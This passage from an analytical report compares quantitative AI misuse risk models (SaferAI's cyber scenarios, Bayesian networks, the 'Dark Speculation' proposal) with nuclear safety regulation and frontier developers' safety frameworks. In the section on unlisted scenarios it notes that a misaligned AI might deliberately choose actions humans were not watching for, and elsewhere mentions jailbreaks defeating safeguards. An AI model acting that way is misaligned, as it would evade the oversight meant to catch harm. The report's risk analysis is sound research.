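Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the most detailed procedure. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks. They want to support claims such as "if a model scores above this level on a benchmark, expected damage will probably exceed $1 billion a year", which a company or regulator could compare with a risk threshold. Their method has six steps:

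1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps an attack needs, and the damage if it succeeds.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose tests of AI ability, usually benchmarks, that are relevant to each quantity.
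5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate for the whole scenario.

The calculation at the end is

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance that one step succeeds if the earlier ones have. This allows for steps that depend on each other. The calculation does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

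Smaller steps are easier to match with a benchmark, and experts find them easier to estimate. But if analysts split "gets into the network" into three specific techniques, they may leave out a fourth that an expert's overall judgement would have covered.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts would catch bad figures when reviewing a scenario. They falsified three of its twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but they tested only one person.

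### One scenario in numbers

In this example, which uses invented figures, criminal groups break into small companies and lock their data for ransom. The last column shows the yearly damage with AI when one input varies across its plausible range and the others stay at their best guesses.

| Input | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, plausible range | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
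| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 | 100–400 | $321–1,283 million |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 24 | 20–30 | $401–601 million |
| Chance of getting in | 25% | 45% | 35–60% | $374–642 million |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% | 60% | 50–70% | $401–561 million |
| Chance of locking the data | 90% | 90% | 90% | $481 million |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | $400,000–1 million | $350–875 million |

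Without AI, there are 225 successful attacks a year, which cause $112.5 million of damage. With AI, there are about 875, and the damage is $481 million, more than four times as much.

Attackers' better chance of getting in contributes most to this increase, because it multiplies the damage by 1.8. But the damage estimate varies most with the number of groups, because that is the most uncertain input. Even if attackers always got in, the damage would be about $1.07 billion, less than the damage with 400 groups.

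Suppose a regulator allows AI to add no more than $500 million of damage a year. The best guess of $369 million is within that limit, but the increase would exceed it if there were more than about 191 groups, which is well inside the plausible range. The regulator's decision therefore depends on the number of groups, which no test of the AI model can measure.

### How the experts made their estimates

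*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and measures all harm in dollars.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. They estimated quantities for only one scenario, in which moderately skilled attackers hold small companies to ransom. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those limits. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters and estimated everything again. With ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

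The levels of ability came from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An expert would assume that a particular task was the hardest an AI could reliably do, then estimate how well attackers would do with that AI.

Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so for the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

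The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and calculates the total damage. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain that total is. Drawing all the values from the same expert preserves links between that expert's estimates, such as a tendency to be pessimistic about everything.

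### What the cyber models showed

The study estimated the expected damage without AI help and with AI at two levels of ability. The best AI of October 2025, which could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. A hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks increased the damage considerably further. In 2026 Astra scored 100% on a different benchmark, ExploitBench, so the estimates for the hypothetical AI may now be the more relevant ones.

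No single quantity explained the increase across all the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because frequent attacks attract the police. AI tended to help most with three steps of an attack: getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage. There was no clear sign that AI would lead ransomware groups to move from small companies to large ones.

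In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI at the October 2025 level appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts' rationale was that unreliable AI tools might slow or mislead skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates, which lowered the average even where the best guess had hardly changed. The reduction is therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

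The phishing result has a different weakness. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI can persuade people, so the researchers had to infer this from its skill at hacking.

The uncertainty was large even in the scenario that the human experts estimated. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human estimates of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated ones.

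The average of the human estimates also lay above the middle half of the results. This happens when a few very high estimates pull up the average. Suppose eight experts think AI will double the damage and the ninth thinks AI will multiply it by 50. The average factor is 7.3, and three-quarters of that comes from the ninth expert's estimate. A company that used the median would plan for a factor of two.

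Some answers also look like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. They see the main benefit as showing experts exactly where they disagree, which seems right. In the ransomware example, someone who expects $481 million of damage and someone who expects $1.28 billion can find out that they disagree only about the number of groups. If both had said "substantial risk", they might not have noticed the disagreement.

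The estimates also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so they describe the risk before safeguards. To use them for a release decision, a company would have to estimate how much of the added damage its safeguards prevent. If safeguards prevented 90% of the added damage in the ransomware example, about $37 million of the $369 million would remain.

The researchers have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, where there are many past incidents. Similar calculations exist for biology. Murray and colleagues cite one by Luca Righetti, who estimated how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become if AI raised the share of science students able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Because there have been so few biological attacks, such an estimate relies even more on judgement.

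Broad ranges may suit this kind of evidence better than single figures. Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm, then place the result in one of several bands that each cover orders of magnitude. Experts can agree on a band more easily than on a number, but two risks in the same band may differ tenfold.

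### Updating a Bayesian network

The SaferAI experts' estimates stay fixed unless someone repeats the exercise. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed using Bayesian networks to keep estimates of cyber risk up to date. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which ones affect which, and a set of probabilities for each variable. When someone learns the value of one variable, the rules of probability determine how the probabilities of the others should change. SaferAI also built its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but mainly to combine its estimates.

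Jackson and colleagues object that most companies' cyber thresholds are yes-or-no limits that use vague terms such as "meaningful" help. The AI developer Magic is one of the few exceptions, with a threshold that includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws. The final variable in a Bayesian network could be the risk itself, with a probability for each level from "low" to "intolerable".

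They sketch a network for phishing, in which an AI's skill with language and a company's email filter both affect whether an employee opens a malicious email. They also cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails from a fully automated AI system, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. The following small network uses those two rates, and its other figures are invented:

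| Variable | With capable AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker is of this kind | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that an email gets past the filter | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of a click if it does | 54% | 12% |
| Chance of a click per email sent | 5.4% | 0.6% |

The overall chance of a click is 0.4 × 5.4% + 0.6 × 0.6%, or about 2.5% per email.

Now an employee clicks on one of the emails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the attacker is using capable AI becomes

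(0.4 × 5.4%) / 2.52% ≈ 86%.

If the attacker keeps using the same method, the chance of a click on the next email rises to about 4.7%. If the company had set its limit at 4%, this one click would have moved the risk from acceptable to unacceptable. A capability threshold could not have detected the change, because no AI model had become more capable. The network can also help the company choose a response. For example, a better filter that let through only 5% of the AI-written emails would bring the chance of a click back down to 2.4%.

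The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. An analyst who had put the chance of capable AI at 10% would raise it to 50% after the click and put the chance of another click at 3%. Two analysts could therefore apply the same rule correctly to the same evidence and disagree about whether the company had passed its limit. More evidence would bring their estimates closer together, but there may not be much for rare attacks.

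Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn the results of AI tests into the probabilities used in a network. Someone also has to keep revising the network, including its choice of variables, as attacks change. They do not propose a numerical limit, because they think society should decide when a risk becomes intolerable.

### Keeping storytellers and underwriters apart

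SaferAI's method and Bayesian networks both need a scenario to start from. *Dark Speculation*, by Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors at Harvard, focuses more on where scenarios come from. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Nobody can estimate the probability of an event in the last group, so the paper aims to move as many events as possible out of it.

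Their model is an exercise for American insurers under the government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. It describes a car bomb in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. It also gives the street corner, the wind direction and the districts the contamination would reach. Insurers must estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, but they do not have to estimate how likely the attack is.

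Carpenter and his co-authors would extend this exercise to AI and add probability estimates. In their proposal, a public or private agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to make a nerve agent and release it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The agency publishes the scenario with a new estimate of the total risk, then writes another scenario.

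They express the total loss over a period t as

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that period and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of λ per year. If the average loss is ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ × t. For instance, a catastrophe that happens once every ten years on average and costs $2 billion has an expected loss of $200 million a year. There would be no loss at all in about 90% of years, so a few quiet years would be weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

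The same formula can be used to estimate how much risk an analyst misses by looking only at past events. If she thinks, on her own, of a quarter of the risk the exercise would have uncovered, her estimate in this example is $150 million a year too low.

Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that assuming catastrophes are independent is a simplification. After one group discovers a new way to misuse a model, others may copy it, and damage to a power grid can spread to banks and transport.

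Separating the scenario writers from the underwriters is meant to prevent false alarms. People who spend weeks writing about a catastrophe may come to think it likely, and an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban something harmless. Underwriters who did not write the scenario can read it sceptically and give it odds close to zero.

This works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and his co-authors also consider what happens if both are equally anxious, and find that an analyst who skipped the exercise might then avoid a false alarm. Ordinary insurers can eventually check their underwriters' judgments against claims, but there may be no evidence to correct judgments about a catastrophe that has never happened.

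### Do detailed stories distort the odds?

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely while actually making it less likely. Separating underwriters from the writers keeps them from being attached to the story, but its detail can still make it seem more likely to them.

It can also be unclear whether the odds refer to the exact scenario or to the wider category. The chance of that exact bomb on that Atlanta street corner on that date was practically zero, but a government needs to know the chance of any similar attack. An underwriter who gives odds for the exact story will set them far too low for this purpose, while one who considers the whole category may be influenced by how convincing the story is. SaferAI's procedure for setting thresholds includes a step for working out how a scenario relates to the wider category, but that step also requires judgement.

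It would help to give the people estimating frequency only a short description of the category, such as "a radioactive bomb in any large American city". The people estimating losses need the detailed story, because an insurer cannot calculate its losses without knowing which buildings are affected. The terrorism exercise already uses the detailed story only for losses.

Breaking a scenario into steps can also make the estimate too low. SaferAI describes attacks using a public catalogue of 14 tactics, although most attacks do not need all of them. If an attack did need 14 steps, it would succeed 23% of the time if each step had a 90% chance of success, and 49% of the time if each had a 95% chance. Slightly underestimating each step would roughly halve the result. This is an easy mistake to make, since an expert may picture only one way of completing a step when an attacker could try several.

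Adding detail to a scenario tends to raise people's estimates of its probability when they judge it as a whole, but can lower them when they multiply the probabilities of its steps. Researchers could ask one group for an overall estimate and another for the probability of each step. A large gap between the overall estimate and the product of the step probabilities would be a reason to distrust both figures.

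### Scenarios that nobody listed

Adding up the risk from a list of scenarios leaves out the risk from scenarios not on the list. SaferAI's taxonomies of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations. The cyber study modelled nine of them, and the selection favoured attacks that had been common in the past. Each modelled scenario may also include ways for an attack to succeed that the researchers did not think of. Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term for these, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

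Allowing for unknown attack routes can raise a risk estimate substantially. If an attacker has two known ways to succeed, with chances of 2% and 3%, the chance that at least one works is about 4.9%. Adding a 5% chance of success by some unknown route raises the total to 9.7%. Nobody has a good way to choose that 5%, which was Shackle's objection to reserving probability for "something else". But leaving out unknown routes amounts to setting their probability to zero, which is almost certainly too low.

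Murray and colleagues reply that new kinds of attack will probably make up only a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime but less convincing for catastrophes, where most of the concern is about unprecedented events. They also expect their method to underestimate the total risk when a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling those attacks separately.

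*Dark Speculation* tries to lengthen the list of scenarios, but its estimate also leaves out events that nobody has imagined. The paper warns that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about what remains. It adds that a misaligned AI might deliberately choose actions that humans had not thought of and were not watching for, and therefore suggests keeping some scenarios secret.

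Because of these omissions, the total is more useful for showing that a risk is too high than for showing that it is acceptable. Adding the missing scenarios could push a total from below a limit to above it. If the total already exceeds the limit and its estimates are sound, adding them can only strengthen the case for acting.

For common kinds of attack, researchers could check how complete their list of scenarios is by asking, after each serious incident, whether the list had included it. If three in ten incidents were missing from the list and did similar damage to the rest, an estimate of $350 million a year should be $500 million. This check would come too late for the first engineered pandemic.

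### Use in actual decisions

None of these papers reports a developer or government using such a model to decide whether to release or pause an AI system. Jackson and colleagues hope developers will use Bayesian networks before release in the future.

Companies' published risk assessments also show little sign of such calculations. Google DeepMind comes closest by estimating the cost of each step of a cyberattack, but it does not estimate the probability of harm.

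The models may already be good enough for some decisions. In the ransomware example, safeguards that cost $50 million a year and prevent 90% of the added damage would be worth their cost even if any one input were at the bottom of its range. A one-year pause that cost $1 billion and prevented all the added damage would be worthwhile only if there were more than about 347 criminal groups, with the other inputs at their best guesses. To decide on the pause, a company would need a much better estimate of the number of groups, probably from the police or intelligence agencies.

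## Nuclear regulation: scenarios and probabilities in one system

For decades, nuclear regulators have used models that put probabilities on scenarios. They require a power plant to withstand a list of accidents, and they also consider estimates of how often its core would be damaged. A low estimate does not by itself exempt a plant from having to withstand the listed accidents.

### Accidents that a plant must withstand

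A design-basis accident is one that a plant's designers must assume will happen. The standard example is a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. Engineers do not expect such a break during the plant's life, but the plant must withstand one without exposing people nearby to more than a set dose of radiation. This approach is deterministic, meaning that it assesses safety without considering how probable or frequent an event is (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, 2024).

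The analysis is deliberately pessimistic. In its consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says the operator should assume that the worst single failure in the safety equipment happens during the accident, while other equipment is out of service for permitted maintenance. If one pump is enough to cool the core, the plant needs three, because one may fail while another is being maintained.

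Probability still helps to decide which accidents go on the list. Under the draft, an operator may leave out equipment faults that it expects less often than about once in 100,000 years. For natural hazards such as floods, the cut-off lies between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years. The plant must cope with every listed fault, whether it is expected once in 1,000 years or once in 50,000, although the draft allows a higher radiation dose from the rarer fault.

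ONR also tells operators not to avoid the requirements by subdividing similar faults. An AI developer could get under a risk limit in the same way, by splitting one kind of attack into narrow scenarios.

### Estimating how often the core would be damaged

Probabilistic risk assessment traces the ways an accident could develop, including those in which several safety systems fail. An event tree starts with one disturbance and branches wherever a system can work or fail. In an example with invented figures, a plant loses its grid connection once every 25 years on average, or 40,000 times in a million years. It then needs another way to cool the core.

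| Emergency generators | Steam-driven pump | Grid power returns in time | Result | Times per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work (99.8%) | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 39,920 |
| Fail (0.2%) | Works (95%) | Yes (90%) | Safe | 68.4 |
| Fail (0.2%) | Works (95%) | No (10%) | Core damage | 7.6 |
| Fail (0.2%) | Fails (5%) | Yes (50%) | Safe | 2 |
| Fail (0.2%) | Fails (5%) | No (50%) | Core damage | 2 |

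Power is less likely to return in time if the pump fails, because the core then overheats sooner. The two rows that end in core damage add up to 9.6 per million years, or about once in 104,000 years. Analysts repeat this calculation for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and other disturbances, then add the results to get the plant's core damage frequency.

The 0.2% comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose the plant has two generators and each fails 3% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail 0.09% of the time (0.03 × 0.03). But contaminated fuel or a flood could disable both at once. If these shared causes add 0.11 percentage points, the total is 0.2%. An analyst who forgot the shared causes would underestimate the likelihood of core damage in this example by more than half.

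### How the two methods came together

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The team also found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that the design rules focused on.

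In 1978 an independent review praised the method but concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a valve that stuck open and several operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident was much closer to those Rasmussen's team had highlighted than to a large pipe break. The study had been useful for finding weak points even though its overall estimate was unreliable.

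The NRC's 1986 safety goals limit the risk from a nuclear plant to 0.1% of the other risks that people face. Americans' chance of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal for early deaths from reactor accidents was about 5 in 10 million a year. Deaths also depend on the wind, the local population and how quickly people evacuate, so the NRC mostly uses two earlier events, core damage and a large early release of radioactive material, as stand-ins. Koessler and colleagues cite US nuclear regulators as a precedent for using a risk limit to work out which safety measures to require.

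In 1995 the NRC decided to use probabilistic assessment more widely to complement its deterministic rules. Under this approach, called risk-informed regulation, an estimate informs a decision but does not determine it.

The latest US rules for new reactors, known as Part 53, keep both methods. Design-basis accidents have a fixed dose limit of 25 rem over two hours, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). For other accidents, the federal code requires both risk estimates and defence in depth, or several layers of protection (eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*).

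### Numerical limits in the US and the UK

*An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (NRC, 2018) sets out how much extra risk the NRC will accept when an operator asks to change a licensed plant. The last column of this table applies the guidance to the event tree above, using a hypothetical operator who wants to take generators out of service for longer repairs. This would raise the 0.2% chance that both fail.

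| Increase in core damage frequency per year | NRC's response | Example: chance that both generators fail |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers the change, normally without needing the plant's total | Rises to 0.22% |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 | Rises to 0.3% |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it | Rises to 0.5% |

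The limits for a large early release are ten times stricter. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan describe the total of 1 in 10,000 as a requirement for US operators, but the NRC calls the figures in its guide indicative and keeps discretion near the boundaries.

These figures apply to each reactor separately. If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one core damage accident in 40 years would be about 33%. Limits on individual AI models would have the same weakness, because the total risk could still grow with the number of models.

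British limits concern the risk to an individual. They stem from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, whose 1986 report recommended official guidelines on tolerable risk (HSE, 1992). For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, ONR uses stricter figures of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

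Between the two limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In British law, this means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This duty matters more than the numbers, which have no legal force of their own. The operator of a plant with a risk of 1 in 20,000 would break the law by refusing a cheap improvement. An old plant slightly above 1 in 10,000 might be allowed to keep running temporarily if its operator could show that no improvement was practicable in the short term.

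### When the two methods disagree

Suppose an operator calculates that removing a backup pump would raise the core damage frequency by 1 in 10 million a year. That is well within the NRC's limit for a very small increase, but the change must also comply with existing regulations, unless the NRC grants an exemption. It must preserve defence in depth and leave sufficient safety margins, and the operator must monitor its effects.

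The reason is that a calculation covers only the failures that analysts have put into it. If there is a 1% chance that they have missed a kind of accident that happens once in 1,000 years and that only this pump would stop, removing the pump adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the calculated increase. NRC staff acknowledge in the guide that a more generous policy could have let operators drop measures that do little to reduce the calculated risk. They rejected it because of uncertainty and because new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

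A high estimate, on the other hand, can lead to a new requirement. Risk assessments showed that a complete loss of alternating-current power, from both the grid and the emergency generators, was a major danger at some plants. The original design rules had not required plants to cope with this, so the NRC added that requirement in 1988.

US nuclear regulation is now moving towards greater use of probabilities. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules in September 2026, including a "more risk-informed, graded approach" to earthquake design. This could remove some pointless requirements, but estimates for the largest earthquakes are among the least certain in the assessment because such earthquakes are rare.

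### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The running reactors shut down and the emergency generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the site. TEPCO, the plant's operator, had designed it to withstand a tsunami of about 6 metres. The water knocked out nearly all the emergency power, and three reactor cores melted.

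The plant had plenty of backup generators, but the same flood disabled almost all of them or the equipment that distributed their power. In the event tree above, shared causes disable both generators 0.11% of the time, but in a flood like this one the figure would be close to 100%.

People had considered the possibility of a large tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi plant before the one in 2011. In 2002, a Japanese government committee estimated that a large tsunami-producing earthquake had about a 20% chance of occurring somewhere along the Japan Trench within 30 years, and about a 6% chance on any particular stretch. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. The company doubted the committee's view and asked engineers to study the question further, and it had not raised its defences by the time the tsunami came.

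A 6% chance in 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. Even if only one in ten of these earthquakes had flooded the site, there would be a flood about every 5,000 years, twice as often as the upper cut-off for natural hazards in the British draft. A regulator using that cut-off would have put the flood on the list, so the accident is a poor argument against using probabilities. TEPCO treated a disputed estimate as a reason to wait. A rule-out test would have required it to prepare until it could show that the danger was not real.

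In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of the disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly $190 billion. At a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, the expected loss is about $38 million a year. That would have justified preparations that didn't require a huge sea wall, such as installing many watertight doors and putting a few generators on higher ground.

After the accident, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable equipment that could help cool the core after an extreme natural event, even one worse than the plant was designed to withstand. Like the hospital generators in the UK's emergency planning, this equipment protects against scenarios nobody has listed.

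### What AI lacks and what it could copy

Nuclear analysts can estimate how likely a generator is to fail because operators test generators regularly and record the failures. They can also compare their estimates of total risk with the operating record. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five of them had suffered severe core damage in three accidents. That is one damaged reactor for every 2,900 reactor-years, a rate over three times the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000, although the reactors' designs varied a great deal.

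AI developers have no such records for catastrophes, and the scenario models of AI misuse depend heavily on how many people will attempt an attack. Nuclear regulators also lack reliable odds for deliberate attacks. American plants must instead be able to defend against a "design-basis threat", a description of the attackers' numbers, weapons and skills. The NRC does not require an estimate of how often such a group would attack.

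Reactors also change slowly. Under NRC guidance, a risk assessment should match the plant as built and operated. This is feasible for a machine that runs for decades, but AI developers replace their models within months.

AI also has no regulator comparable to the NRC. Behrens and Özcan point out that nuclear regulators define acceptable risk, license plants and inspect them, while AI developers largely govern themselves. The NRC maintains its own risk models of every operating American plant. The EU's AI Office can now demand information and test models, but it has far fewer staff than the NRC and does not license models before release. A regulator's independence also matters. Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

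Several nuclear practices would work without any of these conditions. ONR allows inspectors to concentrate on how bad an accident could be when they are unsure how likely it is. An AI developer could do the same and list threat scenarios that its safeguards must withstand. For each scenario, it would assume the most important safeguard had failed and test whether the others still prevented the harm. That assumption is plausible, since Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. The developer would also need to check whether one jailbreak could defeat several safeguards, as one flood disabled nearly all of Fukushima's emergency power.

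A developer could also adopt the rule that a low risk estimate is not enough to justify removing a safeguard. It could publish the scenarios it has left off its list, with its reasons and the evidence that would lead it to add them. If TEPCO had done this in 2008, outsiders could have seen that the company was still studying the possibility of a 15.7-metre wave at a plant built for 6 metres. But a developer that writes its own list can leave out scenarios that its safeguards would not withstand, so a regulator needs the power to make the developer restore them.

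## Comparing the cases: where decisions to act are left open

The five companies, the EU Code and the nuclear regulators all have rules for when to act on a danger and when to go ahead despite it.

| | What starts action | Form of the evidence | What permits release or resumption | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | A Risk Report falls due, or Anthropic releases a new model | Written arguments and ratings such as "low" | A "strong argument" about the risks if Anthropic has a significant lead; otherwise it depends on competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
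| OpenAI (April 2025) | A model appears likely to reach High or Critical | Test scores and expert judgement | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google (version 3.1) | A test score passes an alert threshold | Tests of abilities and a written safety case | A judgement that the residual risk is acceptable | "The appropriate governance function" |
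| Meta (April 2026) | A model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario | Tests that follow the steps of the scenario | Residual risk of "moderate or lower" | A leadership team (2025 version) |
| xAI (June 2026) | Estimated risk reaches a higher tier; xAI has published no tiers | Estimates of probability and severity, which xAI has promised | "An overall judgment" of all the evidence | Unclear (2025 version) |
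| EU Code | A provider prepares to put a model on the market | Scenarios, risk estimates in numbers or words, and capability tiers | The provider's finding that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | The provider; the AI Office can order safeguards or a recall |
| Nuclear regulation | A fault is frequent enough to go on the list of accidents, or a risk assessment reveals a major danger | Analysis of each listed accident, plus event trees and fault trees | The plant withstands every listed accident, and its estimated risk is low enough by published figures | The regulator |

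Only nuclear regulation has published figures for acceptable risk. It is also the only case in which the organisation that wants to go ahead does not make the decision itself. Google has become less clear about who decides. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils, and version 3.0 replaced them with the phrase in the table, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

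### Starting is easier than finishing

Developers add safeguards when a dangerous capability is merely possible. OpenAI did so for biology, Anthropic for Claude Opus 4 and Meta for Muse Spark 1.1, without first having to show that harm was likely. Before release, they have to judge that the residual risk is low enough, but none of them has published a limit for acceptable risk.

OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical capability, and further tests made the company more certain that Astra had one. Testing cannot remove a capability, so a developer that pauses over such a doubt needs a separate rule for resuming. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with the model, describes stronger protections, including stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. Readers can see what OpenAI did, but they cannot work out how much risk remains.

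Suppose that a model without safeguards would create a 2% chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that safeguards prevent 90% of this risk, leaving 0.2% a year. One executive might consider that reduction sufficient. Another might object that the remaining risk is 2,000 times the loosest limit Koessler and colleagues found in other industries for an accident of that size, which is one in a million per year. Safeguards would have to stop 99.995% of attacks to meet that limit. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 60,000 representative attacks without a single success.

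Companies may avoid stating a limit partly because any figure they could show they had met would look recklessly high compared with those for aviation.

There are also better reasons to leave these decisions open. Under the C/L rule, a minor precaution is worth taking at a much lower probability than a far more burdensome halt, so it makes sense for safeguards to start on weak evidence. A company can also argue that the acceptable risk depends on a model's benefits, which vary between models.

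British nuclear regulators deal with varying benefits by setting an upper limit on risk and weighing costs against benefits only below it. Ziosi and colleagues list this approach among the established ways of deciding how much risk to accept. An AI developer could publish only the upper limit and keep its discretion below it. The argument from benefits therefore justifies some discretion, but not the absence of a limit.

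A staged release limits the harm from a mistaken judgement, because the developer can watch a small group of users before admitting more. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying users and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But stages this short reveal only frequent problems. If a serious misuse would happen once a month on average after a full release, the chance of seeing one in the first week is about 21%, and lower if only a few organisations have access.

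### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI first published in December 2025, scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each score is one of seven values, starting at 0% (no mention) and 10% (barely acknowledged) and ending at 100%. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

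| | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Scenarios combined with probabilities | Policy for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 0% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 10% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 10% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 0% | 50% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% | 0% | 25% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 39% | 10% | 50% |

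The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best company on each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by adopting one another's practices. Doing so would help least with risk analysis, where even the best practices combined score only 39%.

The third column scores companies on how far they define the risk they will accept by combining scenarios with probabilities. OpenAI scored 10% for putting figures on severe harm, but it did not say what probability of that harm it would accept. Meta scored the same for saying it hopes to encourage research on quantifying risks. Magic was the only other company to score above zero. All 12 companies scored 0% on a stricter criterion that requires figures for both severity and probability.

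Each of these two criteria counts for about 2.3% of the overall score, so OpenAI would have gained only about two points by giving a probability for every scenario. The low totals mostly reflect other gaps, such as vague safeguards and a lack of risk officers and internal audits.

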